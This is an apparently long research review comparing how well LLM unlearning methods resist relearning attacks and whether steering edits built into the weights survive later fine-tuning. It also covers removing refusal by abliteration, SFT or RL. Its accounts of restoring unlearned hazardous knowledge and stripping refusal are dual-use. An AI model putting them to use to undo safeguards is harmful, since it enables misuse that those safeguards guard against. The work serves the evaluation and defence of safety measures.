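The models weren't matched at the start, either. The RMU model began eight points higher on WMDP than the NPO model. Choi and colleagues report that the original Zephyr scored 59% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so RMU lowered that score by about two points and NPO by about fifteen. Applying RMU more strongly might have made the unlearning last longer.

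SAM treats relearning as an opponent that can move the weights a short distance. Training then looks for weights θ at which the forget loss L stays low even after the worst small move δ:

minimize over θ the maximum of L(θ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

At each update, the program moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that undoes unlearning fastest, computes the unlearning gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the move. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of ρ times the size of the gradient, which favours flat regions where a small move in any direction changes the loss little. The distance needs tuning, because in a separate test on removing books, Fan and colleagues found that a ρ of 0.001 gave little protection and a ρ of 0.1 disrupted the unlearning.

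SAM made all three objectives more robust to these small attacks, though it helped RMU least. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU's narrow edit, which changes only layers 5 to 7 out of 32, while the attacker can change all of them. RMU became more robust when they extended SAM's simulated attack to layers 1 to 7.

SAM looks weaker under a heavier attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* retrained unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models on 80% of the forget set for 100 epochs, then tested them on the remaining 20%. In cybersecurity, the NPO model recovered to 57.1% without SAM and 57.7% with it, compared with 57.6% for the original model. In biology, SAM reduced the recovered score from 66.7% to 61.9%. SAM seems to delay the return of knowledge by some number of updates, which helps a lot when the attacker has 20 examples but very little when the attacker trains on several hundred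 for 100 epochs.

### Hiding knowledge or erasing it

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, matched the starting points more carefully by stopping each method when it reached a common level of forgetting. For the harmful attack on FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about celebrities, they used only questions that the unlearned model answered wrongly, so every model started at 0%. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on other forgotten facts. In a separate test, they retrained each model on 1,000 harmless instructions.

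The models were three-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. The last column of the table is for TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors that scores how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. TOFU scores before the attack were between 14 and 20.

| Method | Llama, forget examples | Llama, harmless data | Qwen, forget examples | Qwen, harmless data | Llama on TOFU, forget examples |
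|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 17 | 53 | 64 | 49 |
| Gradient difference | 48 | 33 | 28 | 23 | 45 |
| DPO | 32 | 15 | 48 | 36 | 87 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 23 | 18 | model collapsed |
| RMU | 53 | 14 | 42 | 24 | 88 |

NPO resisted relearning from the forget examples best on both models, except on Qwen when the attacker had 30% of the forget set. In that case, knowledge recovered to 48% after NPO, 47% after RMU and 43% after gradient difference. The ranking of the other methods changes from column to column. DPO was second best on Llama's celebrity facts but nearly the worst on TOFU, where knowledge removed with DPO or RMU recovered almost completely.

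Some of these differences are probably noise. Several FaithUn scores match fractions with small denominators (68.42% is 13 out of 19, for instance), which suggests that the test sets were small. I would put little weight on gaps of five or ten points in that benchmark, but the jump in RMU's and DPO's scores on TOFU is much too large to dismiss as noise.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to the forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive result means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive contributions. In most of the unlearned models, the negative contributions had grown by more than the positive ones had shrunk, so much of the apparent forgetting came from new suppression of the old knowledge.

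After unlearning with gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one only about 20% of the time in predictions read out from the later layers. A model that knew nothing would score 50%, so one that avoids the right answer this reliably must still carry information about which answer is right.

Gradient difference was more durable with an added penalty that discourages new opposition. Recovery from a tenth of the forget set fell from 48% to 15% on Llama and from 28% to 5% on Qwen, and on TOFU it fell from 45 to 32. The basic objective and the stopping rule were the same with and without the penalty, so this is better evidence than the neuron measurements alone that hiding causes fragility.

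### Comparing models that have forgotten equally

Using the same stopping rule for every method helps, but a model can pass through many states before unlearning stops, and some may be more durable than others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* makes a stricter comparison. It argues that relearning most easily undoes changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most. These few dominant directions carry content that many texts share, while the many minor directions carry detail specific to particular texts. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. The study's method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, which steers the change towards the minor ones.

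The researchers added this to an existing combination of MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions, and CIR, the precise unlearning method from the previous section. In the main results for cybersecurity, the existing combination went from 20.2% after unlearning to 37.2% after relearning, a gap of 17.0 points. The new version went from 25.9% to 31.6%, a gap of 5.7 points. But the new version removed less knowledge to begin with, so there was less to recover, and that alone would shrink the gap.

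To remove this advantage, the researchers saved both models after every epoch of unlearning and attacked each checkpoint separately. They compared checkpoints with almost equal forgetting and similar loss on ordinary text.

| Subject and method | After unlearning | After relearning | Gap | Unlearning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, existing combination | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 | 96 |
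| Cybersecurity, with minor components | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 | 208 |
| Biology, existing combination | 23.2% | 29.6% | 6.5 | 154 |
| Biology, with minor components | 22.8% | 25.4% | 2.5 | 231 |

In cybersecurity, matching the methods' starting behaviour cut the new method's advantage in the gap from 11.3 points to 6.6, so unequal starting points had produced about two-fifths of it. Its advantage in the final score barely changed. The remaining difference is much more convincing than the original, though the new method was still trained for more unlearning steps in both subjects.

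The researchers matched only this pair, so their figures for NPO, RMU and gradient ascent have the usual problem of unmatched comparisons. Their full results are also more favourable to SAM than their summary, which calls its benefits inconsistent. In cybersecurity, recovery was 28.5% when SAM was added to the existing combination and 31.6% when Minor Component Unlearning was added instead.

### Changing only the update rule

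Choi and colleagues kept the objective fixed and changed how training turns a gradient into a weight update. The standard rule, AdamW, scales each weight's update separately. A model's weights form matrices, however, and a spectral update treats each matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient G into independent directions with different strengths, written G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. It then discards the strengths and uses

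new W = old W − η UVᵀ,

so every direction in the gradient gets an equal push. Computing this exactly would take too long for a large model, and the relearning test used an approximation called SOAP.

Each model unlearned a tenth of TOFU, and an attacker then fine-tuned it on a random tenth of that forget set. The spectral versions of gradient difference, NPO and RMU all ended with less extractable text than their AdamW versions. Of the three methods, NPO ended with the least extractable text in both versions, and spectral NPO stayed close to an oracle model trained without the forget set.

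The comparison between AdamW and SOAP is fairest for NPO, because its two versions had forgotten almost equally well at the start. On a memorization score where higher means better forgetting, both scored 0.66 on a one-billion-weight Llama model, and on a three-billion-weight one AdamW scored 0.66 and SOAP 0.65. With gradient difference, AdamW largely failed to make the larger model forget, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.61 for SOAP.

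Fan and colleagues blamed RMU's supposed weakness on its narrow edit, which may contribute but can't be the whole explanation. When Choi and colleagues let RMU train all the weights, not just three layers, NPO still resisted relearning better.

Pushing the weights equally in every direction might work for the same reason as Minor Component Unlearning, since it changes them along directions where the raw gradient would barely move them. Neither study tests this.

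### REPO and the distance explanation

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, removed a tendency to write toxic text. Their method, REPO, uses the same kind of data as DPO, with a harmless and a toxic continuation for each prompt. A small classifier reads the model's activation at each token and tries to tell which kind of continuation it came from, while the model trains to make the two indistinguishable. The objective is

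α × retain loss − (1 − α) × classifier loss,

where the retain loss is the KL divergence from the original model on harmless text.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on ten toxic examples. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 1, on prompts like those used in training, before and after this attack.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 0.281 | 0.208 |
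| REPO | 0.116 → 0.169 | 0.083 → 0.108 |
| DPO | 0.144 → 0.200 | 0.146 → 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.143 → 0.202 | 0.247 → 0.255 |
| RMU | 0.215 → 0.253 | 0.206 → 0.329 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 → 0.438 | 0.160 → 0.161 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity after the attack on both models, but mainly because it started lowest. On GPT-2, toxicity rose by nearly the same amount for all three methods (0.053 for REPO, 0.056 for DPO and 0.059 for NPO). The evidence for REPO is stronger on a broader set of prompts, where the three methods started within 0.024 of one another and toxicity rose by 0.088 for REPO, 0.133 for DPO and 0.147 for NPO.

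On GPT-2, Circuit Breakers, which also works on activations, had nearly the same toxicity as REPO before the attack but was more toxic than the original model afterwards. Working on activations is evidently not enough to make a change durable. But on Gemma, the same attack hardly affected Circuit Breakers.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also report that REPO makes larger changes to the weights. This fits an explanation from a study of image classifiers by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025). *From Dormant to Deleted* found that unlearned models tended to resist relearning better when their weights were further from the original ones, measured by straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights). The team designed unlearning methods around that finding. Two of the researchers also worked on REPO.

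REPO is weak evidence that distance causes resistance to relearning, because it also differs from DPO and NPO in its objective and in where it changes the model. Its largest effects are in the later layers and on the toxic words themselves. Any of these differences could produce both the greater distance and the slower relearning.

The distance the weights move also can't be the cause by itself, because it can matter only when the move changes something relevant. Reordering the neurons within a layer, and the connections to the next layer to match, may move the weights very far, but the network still computes exactly the same outputs and would relearn at exactly the same speed.

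*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* includes a calculation that shows how much the direction could matter. In a simplified model of relearning, a weight change of size d along one direction shrinks over T steps to

d × (1 − ηλ)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature, meaning how sharply the relearning loss bends in that direction. Take two changes of equal size, with ηλ at 0.05 for one and 0.0005 for the other. After 100 steps, relearning has undone all but 0.6% of the first and only 5% of the second. The first change would have to be about 160 times as large to leave as much behind.

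An experiment in the same study also supports this. The researchers removed equal numbers of dominant, middling or random directions from the forget loss. Recovery in cybersecurity was 31.6% when they removed the dominant directions, compared with 36.9% and 37.6% for the other two groups. The experiment did not hold the total distance fixed, so it is not quite a direct test.

Stronger training doesn't explain the resistance very well, either. In early experiments for *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found that longer unlearning runs made models forget more before the attack but left them less resistant to relearning. They suggest that later updates are less robust than earlier ones. Longer runs normally move the weights further, so this result also fits poorly with the distance explanation, although the researchers don't report the distances.

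Within the directions they analysed, they also measured the share of weight change that fell in the 50 most dominant. It was 34% for a simulated attacker and 33–41% for standard unlearning methods, but about 6% for their own method, RepSelect, which was much harder to undo. *Distance Is Not Enough* likewise proposes predicting robustness from whether an update changes weights that matter for the forget set and avoids those that matter for the retain set.

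The distance the weights move therefore looks more like a rough marker of durability than its cause. A method that moves the weights a long way in every direction, as UNDO does, will also move them in the directions that relearning restores slowly. A direct test would vary the direction at a fixed distance, then vary the distance in a fixed direction.

### Why the rankings disagree

NPO resisted relearning better than RMU in the experiments of Fan and colleagues, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found the opposite in two of three subjects. In biology, both methods started at about 26–27%, and relearning raised NPO to 66.7% but RMU to only 49.8%. RMU also did better in cybersecurity, by 2.5 points, while NPO did better on the dates of historical events, by about one point.

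The amount of damage may explain part of this reversal. In Fan and colleagues' study, RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by only about two points and proved fragile. In the later study's biology test, it lowered the score by almost 20 points, more than NPO did, and proved robust. The pattern doesn't hold for historical dates, where RMU also had the lower MMLU score but was no more robust than NPO. RMU also did less damage than NPO in all three subjects when measured by loss on ordinary text.

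In extreme cases, unlearning can seem durable because it has damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while some other versions regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed, which also left them unusable.

The strength of the attack also matters, so a ranking from one attack applies only at that strength. Methods that differ after training on 20 examples can look identical after 60. A much stronger attacker, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, had 1,020 biology questions to train on and defeated every method by trying enough learning rates.

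Results also depend on what the model has to forget. *UNO* (2025) applied several unlearning methods to image generators and compared the resulting models with ones retrained without the unwanted images. Every unlearned model resisted relearning better than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but worse on celebrity faces. For language models, Sondej and colleagues avoid benchmarks such as TOFU, which insert knowledge by fine-tuning before removing it, because such tests may overestimate robustness. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, models unlearned with RMU or DPO recovered far more of the removed knowledge on TOFU than on a benchmark of real celebrities, though the two benchmarks score answers differently.

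Sondej and colleagues limited the damage from every method equally by stopping unlearning once the model's predictions on ordinary text had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.01. They tuned every method for its score after the attack. On biology with Llama-3.1-8B, the standard methods, including NPO, RMU and gradient difference, produced little forgetting within that limit. When the target was a tendency to endorse animal abuse, the standard methods removed as much of it as RepSelect did, but relearning completely reversed their effect. Across five datasets and three models, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after relearning, was 4 to 40 times that of the best standard method.

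## Steering built into the weights and what later training does to it

Unlearning changes a model through many small updates, so it is hard to tell afterwards which part of the weight change mattered. Embedded steering makes a single calculated change along a known direction, so researchers can measure separately how much of the behaviour and how much of the weight change remain after further training. Glass and colleagues did this for five models and found that the two measurements differed greatly.

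### Finding a direction for brevity

One of the behaviours they studied was brevity. They took questions written to draw long answers and ran each model on them with and without an added instruction to be very brief. They recorded the activations at the point where the response begins, averaged each set, and subtracted:

v = mean activation with the instruction − mean activation without it.

Both sets contain the same questions, so the topics largely cancel out, leaving mostly the effect of the instruction. Dividing v by its length gives d, a direction of length 1. Each layer gives a different direction, and the researchers searched for the one that worked best.

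Other ways of finding a length direction also work. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, compared activations from reasoning of over 1,000 tokens and under 100 tokens that the models had produced themselves. Shifting activations one way along the difference lengthened the reasoning in all three models they tested, and shifting them the other way shortened it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a simple predictor of how many tokens remained in a response, then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the direction the predictor had learned. Steering changed the average answer to a school mathematics problem from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. Length therefore does seem to behave like a direction, at least for moderate shifts, but strong shifts at earlier layers disrupted the text.

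### Why changing the weights can replace steering at run time

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total of activations that later layers read. A matrix of weights W turns some internal activations z into a contribution h = Wz. To strengthen brevity, Glass and colleagues scale the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h + a d(dᵀh).

Here dᵀh is a single number, the amount of h along d, and a sets the strength. A positive a amplifies the behaviour, and a = −1 removes everything along the direction. Since h is just W times z, a developer can get the same result by changing the weights once:

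W′ = W + a d(dᵀW).

Suppose activations have only two numbers, which average (5, 2) with the brevity instruction and (3, 2) without it. The difference v is (2, 0), so d is (1, 0), and the first number measures brevity. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). For the input z = (1, 1), W outputs (3, 4). Steering at run time with a = 0.5 raises the 3 to 4.5. The weight edit multiplies the first row of W by 1.5, making it (3, 1.5), so the new matrix also outputs (4.5, 4).

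The table compares this edit with the other common kind of steering, which adds a constant offset, here the whole of v.

| Input z | Original output | Scaled by 1.5 along d | Constant offset of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (4.5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (2, 2) | (6, 8) | (9, 8) | (8, 8) |
| (1, −2) | (0, −5) | (0, −5) | (2, −5) |

Doubling the input of any matrix doubles its output. The scaled outputs follow this rule, since 4.5 becomes 9. No choice of W can produce the offset outputs in the last column, because a matrix that outputs (5, 4) for the first input must output (10, 8) for the second.

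A layer can still store the offset if it has a bias, a fixed list of numbers b that it adds to Wz. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, show that when a steering rule multiplies the activations by a matrix M and adds a constant c, the new weights are MW and the new bias is Mb + c. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also writes steering with a constant vector as a change to the bias. Glass and colleagues are right that the weight matrix can't store the offset, but a developer could store it by adding a bias, which Llama models lack in the relevant matrices.

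In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used a partial substitute to strengthen refusal. Their weight edit adds a push along the refusal direction. The push is roughly the desired size for an average input, but it varies from one input to the next.

The last row of the table shows another difference between the methods. Scaling does nothing when the original output has no brevity component, and would make a negative one more negative. This matters for the brevity results because Glass and colleagues kept the instruction to be brief in their test prompts, so their tests don't show whether the edit also shortened ordinary answers.

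Sun and colleagues' edit also affected some responses much more than others. They removed the component associated with short reasoning from about 2% of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In a model with eight billion weights, the shortest 5% of its reasoning on school mathematics problems grew from 73 to 93 tokens, but average length over all the tests rose by only 3.6%.

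### Five models and two behaviours

Glass and colleagues made two steered versions of each model, one with brevity amplified and one with refusal removed. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already shown for 13 open chat models that removing one direction largely stops refusal, while adding it makes models refuse even harmless requests. It also proved that editing the weights to remove the direction is equivalent to removing it at run time. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely from three Llama models and partially from Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B.

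When steering for brevity, they gave each layer its own strength, chosen to shorten answers while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. In early tests, setting a = 1 in every layer, which doubles the brevity component, had produced degenerate text.

They then made two copies of every steered model and trained them further, updating all the weights. They trained one copy with SFT on about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and the other with RL from human feedback, in which a model trained on human preferences scores the responses. Neither kind of training was meant to undo the steering.

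Their preservation score measures how much of the steering effect is left:

preservation = (original − after training) / (original − steered).

For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of harmful requests originally, 1% after steering and 51% after SFT. Its score is

(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47,

so it kept slightly less than half of the effect. A score of 1 means that the model kept all of it, and 0 means that it returned to its original behaviour. Scores above 1 mean that later training moved the behaviour further in the steered direction, and negative scores mean that it overshot the original.

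These are the refusal rates on 100 harmful requests for the models with refusal removed:

| Model | Original | Steered | After SFT | Preservation, SFT | After RL | Preservation, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
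| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

For the models with amplified brevity, these are the average response lengths in tokens on 300 questions:

| Model | Original | Steered | After SFT | Preservation, SFT | After RL | Preservation, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
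| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

Both behaviours lasted through RL in every model. After SFT, the scores varied widely between models. The mean of 0.73 for brevity is not close to any single model's score, because the three Llamas kept all of the effect, SOLAR lost all of it and Qwen lost most of it. Qwen's score is less reliable than the others, because its answers were already so short that steering removed only 14 tokens, and a rebound of 10 was enough to produce the low score.

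SOLAR and Qwen did worst on both refusal removal and brevity. Their refusal edits were partial while the Llamas' were complete, which could explain the refusal result, but all five models had the same kind of brevity edit. This suggests that something about the models themselves matters, though five models from three families are too few to identify it.

Random variation between runs probably explains little of this. Glass and colleagues repeated one run, RL on Qwen with refusal removed, five times and got refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16. They didn't repeat any of the SFT runs, where behaviour changed much more and might also vary more. The choice of test requests adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.47 runs from 0.38 to 0.57.

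### What the same training does to unsteered models

The preservation score doesn't account for what the same training does to an unsteered model, which mattered in the earlier example of invented models A and B. Glass and colleagues ran two sets of controls. In one, they gave the unsteered models the same SFT and measured refusal, and in the other, they gave them the same RL and measured brevity.

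SFT barely changed refusal in four of the five unsteered models, but in SOLAR it raised the rate from 0.60 to 0.79. The steered SOLAR reached only 0.62, so it still refused less than it would have without steering. The gap between the two versions was 0.56 before SFT and 0.17 after it. By this measure SOLAR kept 30% of the effect, whereas its preservation score of −0.04 suggests that it kept none. Measuring all five models this way raises their average from 0.31 to about 0.38.

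For brevity, the correction instead lowers average preservation. RL shortened the unsteered models' answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average, so it was responsible for some of the brevity in the steered models too. Comparing steered and unsteered models after the same RL gives about 0.86 rather than 1.03, so most of the effect still lasted.

Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after SFT. The Llama scores of 1.00 to 1.22 could mean that the steering lasted, or that training on the SFT data made those models give short answers, which hid some loss of steering.

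### Refusal returned while the edit stayed

The obvious explanation for the return of refusal is that SFT gradually restored the weights that steering had changed. Glass and colleagues tested this in the attention and feed-forward output matrices, where they had made the edits. Their recovery ratio is

ρ = (strength after training − strength after steering) / (original strength − strength after steering),

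where strength means the length of dᵀW, or how strongly the matrices write along the steering direction. A ratio of 0 means that the strength has stayed where steering left it, and 1 means that it has returned to its original level.

The ratio averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs and was below 0.02 in every run. In the SFT runs with refusal removed, it averaged 0.010, even though 69% of the behavioural effect had gone. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not have significantly higher ratios.

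A low ratio rules out a return to the original strength, but it doesn't show which way the weights moved. Suppose steering had removed brevity from the small matrix above, changing its first row from (2, 1) to (0, 0), and later training changed that row to (−0.02, 0.04). The new row has 2% of the original's length, so ρ is 0.02. But none of the original row has come back, because (−0.02, 0.04) is at right angles to (2, 1). The matrix writes along the brevity direction again, but in response to different inputs.

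The real models behaved similarly. Glass and colleagues measured the angle in the six runs that started with the refusal direction completely removed. The average cosine was 0.071, or about 86 degrees. Across all 20 runs, the update cancelled an average of 0.09% of the edit. The maximum was 0.79%, in the SFT run on SOLAR with refusal removed.

Training did, however, change what the matrices write along the steering direction 2.9 times as much as what they write along a random one. In the SFT runs with refusal removed, these changes averaged only about 2% of the original strength, so they could have undone very little of the edit even if they had all worked against it. Deleting a component completely is a large change by the standards of fine-tuning, and it would be surprising if 1,024 small updates had rebuilt it. More interestingly, these small updates were enough to bring back most of the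 refusal.

### Where the behaviour could have come from

Glass and colleagues conclude that the models regained refusal by another path, but they did not identify it. Removing the refusal direction can leave intact a model's ability to recognize a harmful request and its ability to write a refusal. SFT may have connected these abilities through directions that steering did not change. This would resemble the two-weight network described earlier, where a small change to the connection was enough to bring back an intact skill.

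Retraining could also restore refusal through the old direction. A few new weights that respond strongly to harmful requests could write along it again without resembling the weights that steering deleted. Glass and colleagues suspect that the direction no longer controls refusal in the retrained models, but they didn't test this. One test would be to remove the same direction again. If refusal disappeared, the model would still be using it. They also didn't measure changes in the weights that read from the running total, or in the input embeddings, which turn tokens into the first activations.

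Research on knowledge editing gives more direct evidence that a change can fail even when the weights that were altered to make it stay the same. Knowledge editing alters selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated data. In one experiment with Llama 2, they fine-tuned only certain layers. The table gives the share of facts for which the edit worked.

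| Stage | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| After editing | 96% | 100% |
| After training all layers | 98% | 91% |
| After training only the edited layers | 66% | 58% |
| After training only the other layers | 72% | 60% |

Training only the unedited layers left the edited weights unchanged, but many edits still stopped working. An edit evidently depends on the inputs it receives from the rest of the model and on how the rest of the model uses its output. Oddly, training all the layers damaged the edits least. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because each layer has to change more when fewer layers are trained.

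Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found instead that freezing the layers associated with an edit made it last considerably better. These conflicting results make it hard to recommend freezing as a general protection. Both studies found that ordinary fine-tuning can damage edits, and Wen and Zhang found that edited facts are more vulnerable than those a model learned in its original training.

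Finding that a steering edit is still in the weights is weak evidence that it still works. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. They prefer steering at run time when the developer controls how the model runs, because the developer can estimate a new direction after each fine-tune.

### How much the later training data explains

Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between their results to how strongly the later training opposed the steered behaviour. Only about 0.1% of the SFT examples contained a refusal, but that was still around 260 examples. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to restore refusal in a model that had lost it through fine-tuning, so 260 is not a small number. The SFT data had no comparable set of examples that contradicted brevity.

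This explanation fits the Llama models well, since they regained much of their refusal and stayed brief, but it doesn't fit SOLAR, which lost all its added brevity on the same data. Glass and colleagues never varied the number of refusals while holding everything else fixed, which would be the natural way to test it.

The results also don't show whether SFT or RL damages steering more, because the data and settings differed. The RL runs had fewer than half as many updates as the SFT runs and a tenth of the learning rate, which could explain much of the gap between 0.31 and 0.98.

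The most important comparison for the durability of the method itself is missing. Glass and colleagues did not train any model to be as brief as a steered one, or as unlikely to refuse, and then give it the same SFT. Such a model might have lost its new behaviour just as quickly. (Studies that compare run-time steering with DPO address a related question, but in those the steering isn't part of the weights.)

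Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of writing changes into the weights, but the changes are to facts rather than behaviours. They made 100 edits to Llama 2 and then fine-tuned it with LoRA, which lowered the edits' success rate from 86% to 76% for MEMIT and from 93% to 58% for AlphaEdit. Unequal starting points can't explain AlphaEdit's greater loss, because it also ended lower. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that later training can overwrite those directions freely. In unlearning, by contrast, changes along little-used directions were harder to reverse. This difference may depend on whether later training tries to recover the old knowledge or teaches something unrelated. The gap between MEMIT and AlphaEdit also depends on how much of the model later training can change, because full-parameter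 fine-tuning reduced both to about 22%.

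## Three routes to a model that no longer refuses

Glass and colleagues had no trained model with the same behaviour to compare with their steered ones. Kabir and Tiganj come closer to that comparison. They removed refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: SFT on harmful answers, RL with a reward for harmful answers, and abliteration. SFT and RL used the same small set of requests. GPT-4o-mini graded the harmfulness of each model's responses from 1 to 5, and all six altered models scored close to 5.

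Kabir and Tiganj found large differences between the three kinds of model despite these nearly equal scores. They did not put all three through the same benign fine-tuning afterwards, so their results are mainly about side effects and repair.

### What each route cost the model

The table gives scores out of 100 on four tests of general ability. The last column gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with on a second set of benchmarks.

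| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming | Following instructions | Truthfulness | Harmful compliance, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 24% |
| Qwen, SFT | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 45.9 | 67% |
| Qwen, RL | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 74% |
| Qwen, abliteration | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 60.2 | 69% |
| Llama, original | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 23% |
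| Llama, SFT | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 46% |
| Llama, RL | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 45.0 | 81% |
| Llama, abliteration | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 78% |

SFT damaged both models the most and almost completely destroyed Llama's mathematics and programming skills. RL and abliteration barely affected these skills, but RL lowered Llama's truthfulness score by ten points.

I doubt that imitation itself explains the collapse. The SFT and RL runs weren't matched for number of updates, and the SFT runs used a learning rate a hundred times that of the RL runs. Guo and colleagues saw similar damage without any harmful data. After full-parameter SFT on 100 harmless examples, Llama's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 69% to 55%, and after 5,000 it fell to 28%, little better than guessing. Qwen's score fell from 74% to 70% after 100 examples and to 51% after 5,000. With LoRA, Llama still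 scored 65% after 5,000 examples. Llama therefore seems to be more easily damaged than Qwen, and the damage depends heavily on how SFT updates the weights.

A larger comparison found the same ordering, with less damage. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed refusal from six models, three of them reasoning models, by abliteration and by a form of SFT in which only a small share of the examples were harmful. SFT reduced refusal more on three models and abliteration more on the other three. SFT lowered general ability by 13.4% on average and abliteration by 2.2%. After SFT, the models were also 41 percentage points more likely, on average, to make claims in a summary that the source text did not support, while abliteration barely changed that rate.

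However, the models in Halloran's pairs don't have matching behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of harmful requests after SFT and 10% after abliteration. On one small reasoning model, abliteration lowered the refusal rate only from 81% to 71%, yet it damaged general ability more than SFT did. Most of the SFT examples were also harmless text unlike the usual questions and answers, which could explain some of the damage to instruction following.

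The last column of the table casts doubt on the matching in Kabir and Tiganj's study too. The three Qwen models are reasonably close on the second test, but Llama complied with 46% of requests after SFT and 81% after RL, even though both versions scored nearly 5 on the first test.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Kabir and Tiganj also asked each model to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The model rated how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much practical help towards harm an answer would give. They took the ratings from the probabilities the model gave to the labelled options, so a badly formatted answer could not affect the result.

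The RL models gave almost the same ratings as the originals. They would comply with a request and, when asked, rate it as one a safe assistant should refuse. The ratings collapsed after SFT in both families. After abliteration, they stayed near the original level in Llama but fell partway in Qwen.

Other work also separates recognizing harm from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that a model's activations at the end of the user's instruction reflect whether the request is harmful, while its activations at the end of the whole prompt reflect whether the model will refuse. They then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, while steering their activations along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but steering along the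 refusal direction generally did not.

Recognising harm and refusing are connected, because steering along the harmfulness direction also made models refuse harmless requests. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) suggests that the connection runs through the attention heads that carry the refusal signal. Without those heads, even a very large increase in the recognition signal did not produce a refusal.

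Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changes its internal harmfulness signal. Kabir and Tiganj measured something different, so the collapse they found after SFT does not necessarily contradict this result. A signal can be present in the activations even if the model can no longer use it to answer a question.

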